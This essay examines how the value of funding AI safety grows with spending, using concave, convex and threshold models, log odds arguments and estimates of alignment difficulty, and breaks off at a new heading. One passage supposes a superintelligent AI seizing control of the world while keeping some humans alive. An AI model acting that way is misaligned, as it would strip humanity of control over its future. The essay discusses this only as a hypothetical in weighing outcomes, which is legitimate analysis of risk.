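# Does the value of a future with advanced AI rise faster than the resources spent on making it safe?

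## What it means for value to grow faster than resources

AI safety is the research, engineering and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, including causing a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. Foundations, governments, AI companies and individual donors fund this work, and each has to decide how much to give and to what. The decision depends partly on how the expected value of the future, meaning the average value of all possible outcomes weighted by their probability, changes as the total resources spent on safety rise. The *return curve* is this expected value as a function of those resources, which are mainly money but also include labour and time. Nobody can observe the curve directly.

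Two funders who agree that safety work is valuable can still disagree about how its value grows with spending, and this affects how they should give. If each additional million dollars adds less value than the last, a funder does well to spread grants across many areas, look for neglected ones, and take other funders' spending as given. If each additional million adds more than the last, a funder does better to concentrate grants, a contribution may be worth little unless others join in, and neglect can be a reason to avoid an area.

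### The shapes in numbers

The invented figures below give the total value, in arbitrary points, that three fields produce at different levels of spending. The number in parentheses is what the latest $10 million added.

| Total spent | Diminishing returns (concave) | Increasing returns (convex) | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $10 million | 40 (+40) | 4 (+4) | 8 (+8) |
| $20 million | 65 (+25) | 16 (+12) | 40 (+32) |
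| $30 million | 80 (+15) | 40 (+24) | 76 (+36) |
| $40 million | 88 (+8) | 88 (+48) | 88 (+12) |

A return curve is concave where each further unit of resources adds less value than the one before, and convex where each adds more. An S-curve is convex at low spending and concave at high spending. *Marginal value* is the value that the next unit adds, which is the slope of the curve, and *average value* is the total gain divided by total spending. At $40 million, the three fields have the same average, 22 points per $10 million, but their last $10 million added 8, 48 and 12 points. The average is useful for judging whether the entire programme was worth its cost, but choosing where the next grant should go requires the marginal value.

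In the convex column, value grows faster than resources, since doubling the budget from $20 million to $40 million raises value from 16 points to 88. Fixed costs can also make value grow faster than resources, even where marginal value is not rising. Suppose a field must spend $5 million on set-up before it produces anything, and every $1 million after that adds 4 points. It has 20 points at $10 million and 60 at $20 million, so doubling the money triples the value. The average value per dollar rises because the set-up cost is a smaller share of the larger budget.

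No return curve for AI safety can stay convex forever, if only because the chance of a good outcome cannot exceed 100%. The practical dispute is about the range of spending over which the curve is convex and whether actual budgets fall within it.

### From money to value in three links

Three separate relationships connect a grant to a better future: money buys safety effort, effort changes the chance of success, and the chance of success determines expected value. *Success* here means whatever outcome an author counts as AI going well. Often that is the absence of an existential catastrophe, which is one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

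Each extra dollar buys less effort once the best researchers have jobs and the best projects have grants. At a small scale, the opposite can be true. *Stop assuming ‘declining returns’ in small charities*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, explains that as an organisation grows, specialists replace people who had to do everything, and fixed costs such as legal registration are spread over more output. Output per added worker therefore rises at first and falls only when the organisation nears the limits of its market and becomes bureaucratic, so total output follows an S-curve. The main supporting example was Giving What We Can, a charity with about five staff that asks people to pledge part of their income, and whose cost per new member was falling. This is weak evidence, and it concerns single organisations. Once one organisation has all the funding it can use well, a funder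 can move on to the next, so total output across many organisations grows roughly in proportion to funding.

The link between resources and value also depends on timing. *Returns functions and funding gaps* distinguishes the budget a charity expects for the coming year from unexpected money that arrives during it. Unexpected money most likely has diminishing returns, while a larger planned budget may have increasing returns. The AI researcher Christiano (2013) gives a reason in *Risk aversion and investment for altruists*. Someone who has thought of only one good use for $1 million would achieve far less with a second million if they had to spend it immediately. Time to plan narrows this gap but does not close it.

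Many of the arguments for increasing returns concern how effort affects the chance of success. The best known assumes a *threshold*, an amount of effort below which efforts fail and above which they succeed. A more gradual version uses *log odds*, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If each unit of effort adds a fixed amount to the log odds, say enough to double the odds, then a 1% chance becomes about 2% and then about 4%, whereas a 50% chance becomes 67%, then 80%, then 89%. The chance of success is therefore convex in effort below 50% and concave above it. Authors who equate success with surviving a long dangerous period instead use the *hazard rate*, the chance of catastrophe per year given survival so far. Equal cuts in the hazard rate bring growing gains in the chance of survival. A constant hazard of 3% a year leaves a 5% chance of lasting a century,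 while 2% leaves 13% and 1% leaves 37%.

Expected value may increase linearly with the chance of success. If the only outcomes are success, worth S, and failure, worth F, then expected value is p × S + (1 − p) × F, where p is the chance of success, and every percentage point of p is worth the same. The relationship is nonlinear only if effort also changes how good the successes are or how bad the failures are.

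The links can curve in opposite directions, and then the shape of the whole depends on their relative strength. Write the effort that m dollars buy as e = E(m), and the chance of success at that effort as P(e). The chance of success as a function of money is P(E(m)). Its second derivative is positive where the curve is convex and negative where it is concave, and the formula in ProofWiki's *Derivative of Composite Function* makes it

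P″(e) × E′(m)² + P′(e) × E″(m).

One prime marks a slope, and two primes mark the rate at which the slope changes. P′ is positive because more effort raises the chance of success. If that chance is convex in effort, P″ is positive, which increases the sum. If effort is concave in money, E″ is negative, which reduces the sum.

The same belief about how much effort success requires can imply constant, diminishing or increasing returns to money, depending on how much effort the money buys. Suppose success requires some unknown amount of effort between 0 and 10 units, and the probability density of each amount is proportional to its size. The chance that e units are enough is then (e/10)², a convex function, so five units give a 25% chance and ten give certainty. If m million dollars buys √m units of effort, the chance of success is m/100, and each million adds exactly one percentage point. If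 effort instead grows with the cube root of money, scaled so that $100 million still buys ten units, the first $50 million brings a 63% chance of success and the next $50 million adds only 37 points. If effort grows in proportion to money, on the same scale, the first $50 million brings a 25% chance and the next $50 million adds 75 points.

A threshold at a known position is an exception, because the curve jumps there and has no second derivative at the jump. More expensive effort only moves the jump to a larger budget. But nobody claims to know exactly how much work would make advanced AI safe, so saying that the problem has a threshold doesn't settle the shape of the curve from money to value. Effort also has no natural unit. An analyst who counts researcher-hours may find the diminishing returns between effort and success, while one who counts useful results will find them between money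 and effort. Only the curve from money to value doesn't depend on that choice.

### Small donors, large funders and donors who act alike

A donor who gives $10,000 to a field that spends $100 million raises its budget by 0.01%. Over so small a change, any smooth curve of value against spending is nearly straight, so the gain is roughly the gift multiplied by the slope, and the donor can mostly ignore how the slope changes. A foundation that raises the same field's budget from $50 million to $100 million has to account for that change. If returns are logarithmic, every doubling of total spending adds the same value, and the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total. The donor's last dollar is then worth 0.01% less than the first, while the foundation's last dollar is worth half as much as its first.

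However, a donor's small size doesn't justify assuming linear returns if other donors' giving rises and falls with theirs. Christiano started from the intuition that one donor among a world of philanthropists faces roughly linear returns, but then noted that people give more when they are richer. If investors in general do 10% better, he would expect about 10% more money for any given cause, whether it has one donor or a million. The economist Trammell (2023), in *Against much financial risk tolerance*, makes the same point with a billionaire who divides $1 billion among 1,000 managers. If the best portfolio for the whole is 60% stocks and 40% bonds, no manager should put everything in stocks on the grounds that $1 million is a small part of the total, since the accounts rise and fall together. Both were writing about investment risk, but the reasoning applies wherever donors respond to the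 same influence. If an essay persuades a thousand people to fund AI safety, their combined gifts may be large enough that returns are no longer roughly linear.

There are few measurements of how much the curve bends. Economists describe the bend with a number that is 0 for a straight line, 1 for a logarithm and higher for curves that flatten faster. A staff member of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, replying to Trammell, reported an estimate of about 0.38 for the charities that the evaluator GiveWell rates most highly, which means that when annual spending rises by 10%, marginal cost-effectiveness falls by about 3.8%. The staff member also argued that the curve for a broad cause should bend less than the curve for any one of its parts, because extra money can move on to the next-best part. Trammell agreed that this matters a great deal, but wrote elsewhere in the discussion that there were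 no good public estimates of curvature for reducing existential risk. The GiveWell figure is a poor substitute because it comes largely from proven health programmes that can expand into new places, whereas most AI safety work is research.

### What the shape does to a funder's rules

Diversification is the simplest rule to test against the table. A funder has $40 million to spend on two identical fields. If both have diminishing returns, an even split produces 65 + 65 = 130 points, and putting everything into one produces 88. If both have increasing returns, an even split produces 32 points, and putting everything into one produces 88. If both have S-curves, the best choice depends on the budget: $20 million is best spent on a single field (40 points, against 16 for an even split), while $60 million is best split evenly (152 points).

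Always funding the option with the highest marginal value is a strategy that also depends on concavity. When every curve is concave, the best use of the first dollar remains part of the best plan however large the budget becomes, so a funder can proceed one grant at a time. The strategy fails when a funder must choose between the convex field and a dependable alternative that yields 10 points for every $10 million. The first $10 million would add only 4 points in the convex field, so a funder who compares marginal values at each step never funds it. With $40 million, that funder ends with 40 points, while spending the full amount in the convex field would have produced 88.

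Fixed costs and lumpy projects are the ordinary causes of this trap. A laboratory has to pay for premises, security and computers before it runs an experiment, and a half-built bridge carries no traffic. Such projects are better assessed at full size, by multiplying the value a project would have if it worked by the chance that it works at that budget, then dividing by the entire cost. Small errors in the estimate then have large consequences. The convex field averages 22 points per $10 million at full size, so a dependable alternative worth 21 should receive none of the $40 million, and one worth 23 should receive all of it. A revision of that size between two smoothly concave fields would shift the best split only slightly. Convexity can also make it reasonable to gamble for a larger budget.

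How much funders need to coordinate also depends on whether the field is concave or convex. Suppose four funders have $10 million each and choose between the dependable alternative, which adds 10 points per funder, and one of the fields in the table. If the field is concave, they need to know only what the others have already spent. The first three enter the field, adding 40, 25 and 15 points, and the fourth chooses the alternative because the field would now add only 8. Their total of 90 is the best they could have reached by planning together. If the field is convex, a funder who enters alone adds 4 points and one who enters last adds 48. All four may choose the alternative, for a total of 40 points, and none can improve the total by switching alone, although all four in the field would produce 88. Pledges that bind only when the total reaches a target can solve this problem. The essayist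 Tomasik describes a related weakness in young charities with few willing funders, because a shortfall can keep a project from ever getting established, and a sudden windfall does not repair the damage quickly, since charities take time to grow.

The preference for neglected problems rests on a stronger assumption than concavity. It usually assumes that impact equals a constant, representing the problem's importance and tractability, times the logarithm of the resources r already devoted to it. Marginal impact is then the constant divided by r, so a field with half the money offers twice the return. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* uses this model to show that the preference can mislead even when impact is logarithmic in resources. Well-informed funders with similar values move money until marginal impact is equal across every field they support, after which a small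 budget no longer indicates a good opportunity.

The same essay questions whether charities should be expected to have diminishing returns at all. A firm with increasing returns can cut its prices, take customers from its rivals and expand until returns diminish. A research institute in that position has to convince donors that its next million will do more than its last, which is hard, so it may stay small for years while its returns are still increasing. A thinly funded field could therefore have increasing returns, but the argument doesn't show that any particular field does.

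Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, reached a similar view from practice. He had considered some animal welfare problems, such as the treatment of bait fish and of rodents fed to pet snakes, more promising because almost nobody worked on them. He then noted that a newcomer would have no existing knowledge to build on, an organisation made up entirely of beginners, and supporters who had never heard of the issue. He called this a minor argument against new causes, which the information gained by trying one could outweigh. A commenter concluded that a funder should judge neglectedness relative to the size of the investment, since a large grant can cover set-up costs that would use up a small one.

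*Against neglectedness* takes the point further and applies it to AI. It groups "friendly" AI (AI that reliably acts in humanity's interests) with eliminating an infectious disease and developing a vaccine, as problems that yield almost all their value when the last part of the solution is complete. It argues that every contribution to such a problem is worth the same, so a funder should use the average value of a contribution. That is correct for someone deciding whether to fund the whole solution, but a single donor cannot rely on the average unless others will supply the rest. A single donation changes the chance that the work gets finished, and that change may be almost nothing early on and very large near the end.

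## The claim that success requires a threshold sum

The simplest argument for increasing returns treats AI safety as one job, which people either finish in time or fail to finish. It has four premises:

1. Making advanced AI safe takes some total amount of effort, D, before dangerous systems arrive.
2. A total below D leaves the world as badly off as if nobody had tried.
3. A total of D solves the problem, and anything beyond it adds nothing.
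4. On present plans, the total will fall short of D.

If all four hold, adding to present plans is worthless unless the addition closes the gap to D, in which case it is worth the whole difference between success and failure. Suppose D is $10 billion and the world is on course to spend $7 billion. Another $1 billion or $2 billion would then have no effect on the outcome, but another $3 billion would bring success. On a graph, expected value is flat from zero to $10 billion, jumps, and is flat again. This step is not convex in the strict sense, since marginal value is zero on both sides of the jump. But average value per dollar is highest at $10 billion, so a funder who believes in the step has the same reasons to concentrate money and coordinate with others as a funder who believes the curve is convex.

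The notation comes from the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. In it, the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt used a fixed threshold as a deliberately simple model of problems that people need to solve only once, such as research questions. He acknowledged that luck matters and that some resources are better than others, but thought that allowing for this would not change the results much.

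In *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, the essayist finm (2024) describes an argument that comes up in conversation, particularly about AI alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The argument is that the world is not on track to solve the problem but a focused push would solve it, so nearly all the value of a solution depends on that push. Whether this is right depends on what sort of job alignment is. A railway is of little use until it reaches its destination, but its builders know the cost to within a factor of two or three. A mathematical proof missing one of its 100 steps is also worth far less than a complete one, but when Fermat stated his last theorem, nobody could have said whether proving it would take six months or three centuries. Both jobs are all-or-nothing, but the expected returns to working on them have quite different shapes because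 only the railway's builders know roughly how much work is needed.

Premise 2 is disputable because partial effort may make a failure less bad. Even if we accept the premise, the shape of the curve is uncertain.

The deadline in premise 1 matters more than it seems to. Cotton-Barratt pointed out in a reply to finm that extra work on an all-or-nothing problem often just brings the solution forward, and the benefits of an earlier solution accrue smoothly even when D is known. The main exception he named was problems that must be solved by a particular time. AI safety may well be such a problem, but nobody knows the date. Suppose D is $10 billion, annual spending is r billion dollars, and dangerous systems are equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 20 years. The work takes 10/r years, so the chance of finishing first is 1 − 0.5/r once r exceeds 0.5. Spending $1 billion a year gives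 a 50% chance, $2 billion gives 75% and $4 billion gives 87.5%. Below $0.5 billion a year the chance is zero, and above that returns diminish, even though the threshold D is sharp and known.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Now let the deadline be fixed and D be unknown. Spending x in total succeeds exactly when D is no greater than x, so the chance of success, p(x), is the probability that the threshold lies at or below x. With S and F again the values of success and failure, expected value is

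F + (S − F) × P(D ≤ x).

The slope of this curve is (S − F) × g(x), where g is the probability density of D, the probability per dollar that the threshold lies at that point. The next million dollars changes the outcome only if the threshold falls within that million. Marginal value therefore rises only where g rises. Returns increase if the threshold is more likely to lie in the next billion dollars than in the last billion, and diminish if it is less likely.

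The table gives the chance of success under three beliefs about D. In the first column, D is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $20 billion. In the second, D is equally likely to be anywhere between $0.1 billion and $100 billion on a logarithmic scale, so it is as likely to fall between $1 billion and $10 billion as between $10 billion and $100 billion. In the third, D follows a bell curve centred on $10 billion, with a standard deviation of $3 billion.

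| Total spent | Uniform | Uniform in the logarithm | Bell-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | 20% | 53.4% | 2.3% |
| $8 billion | 40% | 63.4% | 25.2% |
| $12 billion | 60% | 69.3% | 74.8% |
| $16 billion | 80% | 73.5% | 97.7% |
| $20 billion | 100% | 76.7% | 100.0% |

With the uniform belief, the return curve is a straight line, with every $1 billion adding five percentage points. A sharp threshold is therefore compatible with constant returns.

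With the logarithmic belief, each tenfold increase in spending raises the chance of success by about 33 percentage points, so the chance is 33% at $1 billion and 67% at $10 billion. Each doubling adds ten points. Returns are therefore logarithmic, and another $100 million adds about 1.4 points when the total is $1 billion but 0.14 points when it is $10 billion. Cotton-Barratt proposed this belief as a workable approximation for problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten, and it is one way to derive logarithmic returns in research. Returns increase only at the very bottom, where the first $100 million achieves nothing and the next dollar adds more to the chance of success than any later dollar.

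With the bell-shaped belief about the threshold, the probability of success follows an S-curve as spending rises. Raising spending from $4 billion to $8 billion adds 23 percentage points, the next $4 billion adds about 50, and the $4 billion after that adds 23 again. Returns increase up to $10 billion, the most likely threshold, and diminish from there.

Raising the total from $7 billion to $10 billion adds 100 percentage points to the chance of success for someone who is sure that D is $10 billion. It adds 34 points with the bell curve, 15 with the uniform belief and 5 with the logarithmic one. finm warns against the mistake of being sure about D. With the logarithmic belief, the chance that extra spending makes the difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the new total to the old, divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the highest plausible value of D to the lowest. If those values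 were $5 billion and $20 billion, the same $3 billion would add 26 points. The essay recommends a "moderate fatalism", in which contributors accept that they will probably not make the difference and judge the small chance that they will to be worth the effort.

Cotton-Barratt replied that a single best guess can also make work look less valuable than it is. If the best guess for D were $15 billion, the push to $10 billion would seem worthless, but under the logarithmic belief it would still be worth five points. In both cases, replacing the best guess with a range has the same effect on curvature, lowering the peak in marginal value and giving some value to spending on either side of it.

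A donor also can't easily predict how much others will spend. Even if the threshold D were known to be $10 billion, a gift of $1 billion would matter only if everyone else spent between $9 billion and $10 billion. The donor's chance of making the difference is the probability that others' spending falls in that range.

Past failure can make returns appear to increase. Under the uniform belief, if the first $10 billion doesn't solve the problem, the threshold must lie in the second $10 billion. Each further billion then has a 10% chance of reaching it, twice the original figure. In Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic model, $1 billion of unsuccessful work raises the chance that the next $100 million solves the problem from 1.4% to 2.1%. These chances rise because people have learned that the cheap solutions don't exist. Learning this multiplies the rest of the curve by a constant, so it doesn't change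 where the curve bends. People can learn this only if they can recognise success, and in AI safety they may be unable to do so until they have built the dangerous system.

### How much uncertainty restores diminishing returns

The researcher Carl Shulman made the general point in a comment on *Concave and convex altruism*, an essay on what increasing returns would mean for donors. He doubted that the impact of altruistic spending as a whole was convex. He wrote that a convex project would need many special properties, and that uncertainty about what convex projects cost makes expected returns diminish.

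Shulman gave no calculation, and the bell-shaped column shows that his remark isn't true of every kind of uncertainty. The strength of his point depends on how wide the uncertainty is. Suppose the median estimate of D is $10 billion and beliefs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the typical error is a factor of two, there is about a two-thirds probability that D lies between $5 billion and $20 billion.

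| Typical error in the estimate of D | Returns increase up to | Chance of success at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 | $8.5 billion | 34% |
| Factor of 2 | $6.2 billion | 24% |
| Factor of 3 | $3.0 billion | 14% |
| Factor of 10 | $50 million | 1% |

Railway builders are in the second or third row, so it makes sense for them to think in terms of the sum needed to finish. When the threshold is uncertain by a factor of ten, returns increase only for the first $50 million, at which point the chance of success is still 1%, even though the median is the same in every row. Someone who believes in increasing returns therefore has to claim that a threshold exists, that they know fairly precisely where it is, and that it is well above current spending.

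Such knowledge is sometimes possible. Cotton-Barratt described a task with an unpredictable part and a routine part of known size, say 1,000 units of work. Less than 1,000 units cannot be enough, and the chance of success may rise steeply just above that. An AI safety programme would look like this if it could not begin useful work until it had paid for secure computing facilities. He also described a problem with a slow, repetitive solution of known cost, say 100,000 units, and perhaps a quicker, undiscovered one. Returns are roughly logarithmic while people look for the quicker solution, and rise sharply as the budget approaches 100,000. If funders knew of an expensive but dependable way to make AI safe, they would have good reason to raise its full price, but nobody has yet identified one that the field accepts.

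The S-curve is a familiar starting assumption in economics. Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Resource allocation when projects have ranges of increasing returns*, observe that marginal productivity commonly rises and then falls when the output is a probability, such as the chance that a research project succeeds. Their model supports the rule that a small budget should go to one project. It also shows that with a larger budget, a project's best share can change abruptly, and can even shrink, as the budget changes. These results can guide spending when returns follow an S-curve, but they don't establish whether current spending on AI safety is on the rising part of one.

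All-or-nothing success also doesn't require a threshold amount of effort. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu 2026) models a person who thinks up approaches of unknown quality and divides a fixed budget of effort among them. Success arrives at random during work on a good approach, at a rate that depends on the unknown difficulty of the problem. In the simplest case, there is a single good approach and the rate is 10% per $1 billion. The chance of success after x billion dollars is then 1 − e^(−x/10), so the first $10 billion brings a 63% chance and the second $10 billion adds 23 percentage points. Returns diminish from the first dollar whatever the rate, and they still diminish when the rate is unknown, because an average of concave curves is concave.

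When the threshold is uncertain, averaging over many possible thresholds can turn a set of steps into a concave curve, but averaging over concave curves can never produce a convex one. The shape of the curve depends largely on whether alignment is more like digging a tunnel of unknown length, where every metre is necessary, or like a search in which the right idea could come on any day.

### Counting progress in log odds

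The most influential argument that safety work starts out on the flat, early part of an S-curve comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk. He set out the underlying idea in a dialogue about computer security, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017). An investor in a company that makes trading drones asks a security expert to help its complacent chief executive, arguing that even raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. The expert answers that hard work multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. Good advice might reduce the odds against success from 1,000,000 to 1 to 200,000 to 1, a fivefold improvement that still leaves a chance of success that rounds to 0.0%.

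The chance rises from 0.0001% to 0.0005%. The same fivefold improvement in odds would take a project with a 15% chance to 47%. The expert in MIRI's dialogue makes the same contrast, and says that a project with a 15% chance is on the part of the curve where people should look for improvements. These examples illustrate the idea well but are not evidence for it, because the dialogue contains no data on how projects' chances respond to advice or money. Its characters discuss drones, but the argument clearly extends to any new system that must withstand pressures its designers did not foresee.

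Yudkowsky later proposed humanity's log odds of survival as the unit for measuring contributions to AI safety. In this unit the logistic curve becomes a straight line, and a project that doubles the odds adds one bit whether they start at one in a million or at even odds. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* summarises his position as a claim that humanity is very likely doomed and advice to maximise the log odds anyway. It accepts both for the sake of argument but objects to his language of "dying with dignity", because this seemed more likely to discourage people than to help them follow that advice.

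Christiano disagreed with most of Yudkowsky's factual claims but liked the unit, because people with very different views of the danger can use it to agree on how much a piece of work helps. Suppose researchers had a spectacular success in understanding what AI systems know. Christiano might lower his estimate of the risk of doom from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky might lower his from 99% to 98%. The first change divides the odds of doom by 2.25 and the second by 2.02, so the two men would nearly agree about the size of the advance, even though Christiano's estimate would fall by ten percentage points and Yudkowsky's by only one.

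Even if they agreed about the quality of the work, they would also disagree about the returns to the next advance. Another advance of the same size would lower Christiano's figure from 10% to about 5%. That gain of five points is half the size of the last, so the optimist would see diminishing returns. Yudkowsky's figure would fall from 98% to 96%, a gain of two points. This is twice the size of his last gain, so the pessimist would see increasing returns.

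A derivation from the same discussion connects the unit to the threshold argument. Suppose that alignment research must reach a quality of at least T. The quality it actually reaches is uncertain, with an average of μ and a spread that follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one. Research raises μ. The chance of success is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(μ − T)/s)),

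where s measures the spread, and the log odds are (μ − T)/s. Each unit of improvement in μ adds 1/s to the log odds wherever T lies. People who disagree about T can therefore agree about log odds, provided that they agree about s.

The slope of the curve is p(1 − p)/s. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a 50% chance, 0.09 at a 10% chance and about 0.01 at a 1% chance. The slope is greatest at 50%, which is where returns switch from increasing to diminishing. At a 1% chance, returns are increasing, but a unit of effort adds only a twenty-fifth of what it would add at 50%. Yudkowsky said that he had worked hardest when he thought the chance of survival was nearer 50%, because the curve was steeper there. Increasing returns favour heavy spending only if enough resources will be available to reach the steep part.

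The 50% rule also fails for anyone who is unsure where on the curve the world is. Imagine a funder who thinks there is an 80% chance that the probability of survival is 0.1%, and a 20% chance that alignment is easier and the probability is 60%. The overall probability is 12%, which seems to be well within the region of increasing returns. But one bit of progress adds 0.1 percentage points in the first case and 15 in the second, an average of 3.1, and the next bit adds an average of only 2.3. Nearly all the gain comes from the case where alignment is easier, and there returns are already diminishing. A pessimist therefore faces increasing returns only if they are very confident in their pessimism. This is Shulman's point again, with uncertainty about the threshold added to uncertainty about how the work turns out.

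Log odds are also a poor guide to value when funders face a gamble. One plan might have an equal chance of making the probability of survival 0.1% or 1%, while another makes it 0.5% for certain. The first plan is better on average, with a 0.55% probability of survival. But its average log odds correspond to a probability of only 0.32%, so a funder who maximised expected log odds would choose the second. Defenders of log odds replied that the unit is meant as a short-term guide, much as a gambler who expects to make many more bets does well to stake a fraction of the bankroll each time. They agreed that the probability itself matters over the long run, not its log odds.

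### From log odds to money

The logistic curve relates success to effort, which leaves the link from money to effort. A convenient assumption is that effort grows with the logarithm of money, so that each doubling of the budget buys the same amount of progress in log odds. The chance of success at a budget of x is then

p = x^k / (c^k + x^k),

where c is the budget that gives a 50% chance and k measures how well money works. Doubling the budget multiplies the odds of success by 2^k. The slope is k × p(1 − p)/x, and the rate at which the slope changes is

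k × p(1 − p) × [k(1 − 2p) − 1] / x².

Everything outside the square brackets is positive, so returns increase only when k(1 − 2p) is greater than 1. That is impossible if k is 1 or less. For larger k, returns increase until p reaches (k − 1)/(2k) and diminish afterwards.

The same formula also describes a hard threshold whose position is unknown. In that case, k measures how precisely people know D, which gives a second way to judge whether a value of k is plausible. The table uses c = $10 billion.

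| k | Effect of doubling the budget on the odds | Range with a 50% chance of containing D | Chance of success at $1 billion | Where returns begin to diminish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.4 | $1.1–90 billion | 24% | First dollar |
| 1 | × 2 | $3.3–30 billion | 9% | First dollar |
| 2 | × 4 | $5.8–17 billion | 1% | $5.8 billion (25% chance) |
| 3 | × 8 | $6.9–14 billion | 0.1% | $7.9 billion (33% chance) |

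Diminishing returns from money to effort therefore shrink or eliminate the range in which spending has increasing returns, even if we accept Yudkowsky's account of how effort affects success. With k equal to 2, returns stop increasing at a 25% chance of success instead of 50%. With k equal to 1, they never increase, however low the initial chance.

Someone who believes in increasing returns could test that belief by considering whether doubling all spending on AI safety would more than double the odds of success. They could also try to name a range that has at least a 50% chance of containing the threshold, D, and whose top is less than nine times its bottom. In this model the tests are equivalent, since a belief passes either one only if k is greater than 1. Cotton-Barratt roughly defines a problem of unknown difficulty as one where no tenfold range has more than a 30% chance of containing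 D. For someone that uncertain, k would be at most about 0.54, and returns would diminish from the first dollar.

### An attempt to measure the difficulty

Few people have tried to estimate D. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (Dearnaley, 2026) starts from a diagram by Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic. The diagram ranks possible levels of difficulty as trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP (an open problem in computer science) and impossible. To calibrate the scale, Dearnaley asked AI language models for order-of-magnitude estimates of the work that had gone into each project.

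| Project | Estimated person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | About 1700–1900 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 1903–1972 |
| P versus NP, so far | 3,000–6,000 | 55 years |
| AI safety and alignment, so far | 3,600–27,000 | Since 2001 |

Dearnaley then asked how advanced the older projects were when they had received as much work as alignment has. Steam engine safety reached 3,600 person-years around 1870, when engineers had good safety valves and most of the necessary physics, and 10,000 in the 1880s, when they were nearly finished. Rocketry reached the same totals between 1945 and about 1950, when a Moon landing still seemed decades or generations away. He judged that alignment is less advanced than steam safety was at that stage and somewhat more advanced than rocketry was. Alignment will therefore probably take more work than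 making steam engines safe and probably less than Apollo, unless it needs a conceptual breakthrough that more money and staff would not speed up. His gut feeling was that the work is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% excluding routine work that AI systems might take over. He was fairly certain that it is not 40% done.

Assuming 10,000 person-years of work so far, roughly the middle of his range, the threshold D would be 100,000 person-years if the job is 10% done and 50,000 if it is 20% done. Across his full range for past work, D could be anywhere from 18,000 to 270,000.

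The evidence behind those numbers is thin. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT gave estimates of past alignment work that barely overlapped in some cases, and Dearnaley could find no clear reason for the difference. The steam total depends heavily on what counts as safety work, because boiler inspectors account for 10,000 to 20,000 of the person-years. Without them, the component estimates add up to between 2,600 and 9,500, and alignment would already have used as much labour as steam safety needed. The historical figures also measure how much work people did, which may be well above or below what success required. Above all, the estimate of D comes from dividing an uncertain amount of past work by a guess at how much of the field's work is done. A guess of 2% would make the threshold five times higher.

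The analogies are also hard to reconcile with a threshold. Steam engine explosions became rarer gradually, as valves, materials, codes and inspections improved. Dearnaley expects alignment to go much the same way, with many layers of precautions and a long final phase in which people reduce the remaining chances of failure. He compares it to nuclear and aviation safety, and doubts that one hard discovery will solve it. If he is right, the chance of success rises gradually with effort, and D is at best a label for the point at which the remaining risk becomes acceptable.

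His projections are nevertheless worded as if the work had a finishing point and a deadline. He estimates that at a growth rate of 20% a year, the field will in five years have done about two and a half times as much work as it has now. The work will then be 25% or 50% complete, depending on whether it is 10% or 20% complete today. Growth of 50% a year would multiply the total by four and bring it to 40% or 80%. Under premise 2, all these outcomes are worth the same as having done nothing. Dearnaley does not accept that, since he suggests that a field 40% to 80% of the way there might have strong enough evidence to persuade governments to pause AI development while researchers finish the work.

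Even if we accept Dearnaley's range for D, returns could either increase at first or diminish from the start, because he doesn't say how likely the range is to contain the threshold. The top of the range is 15 times the bottom. If the range has a 50% chance of containing the threshold, k is about 0.8, and returns diminish from the first person-year. If it has a 90% chance, k is about 2.2, and returns increase until the field has done about 44,000 person-years of work, more than four times the middle estimate of what it has done so far.

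## Whether all outcomes short of success are about equally bad

Premise 2 of the threshold argument was that a total below the required effort leaves the world as badly off as if nobody had tried. This is a claim about value, and it could be false even if the threshold in effort is real. If the value of success S, the value of failure F and the chance of success p all depend on total spending x, the slope of expected value is

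p′ × (S − F) + p × S′ + (1 − p) × F′.

The first term is the value the next dollar adds by making success more likely. The second is the value it adds by making successes better, and the third is the value it adds by making failures less bad. In the threshold argument, the second and third terms are zero, so only the first remains.

The usual argument for treating all failures as about equally bad is that each loses almost all of the value the future could have had. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of a superintelligent AI system that takes control of the world but keeps some humans alive, much as people have conserved giant pandas. Those humans might live well, but a civilisation from Earth could affect 20 billion galaxies, according to Moorhouse and MacAskill's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). If value is proportional to resources,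 an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would have one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. A loss of control that left humanity an entire galaxy would then be almost exactly as bad as extinction.

The best-known rule built on this idea is *Maxipok*, proposed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It tells anyone acting for the good of all to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. A funder who follows Maxipok needs to know only how spending changes p. Bostrom had earlier argued that utilitarians who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". But he also wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously.

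Forethought calls this condition Dichotomy and argues that it is probably false. In one of its examples, terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian rule would make the future 5% worse for as long as civilisation lasts. If a free future is worth 100 points and extinction is worth zero, expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it, because removing the extinction risk adds one point and authoritarian rule subtracts five. Following Maxipok would still mean choosing the government.

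That calculation still gives every catastrophe the same value, zero. Forethought's example, which concerns differences among the futures that avoid catastrophe, therefore doesn't contradict the premise that all failures are about equally bad.

### Near misses and futures worse than extinction

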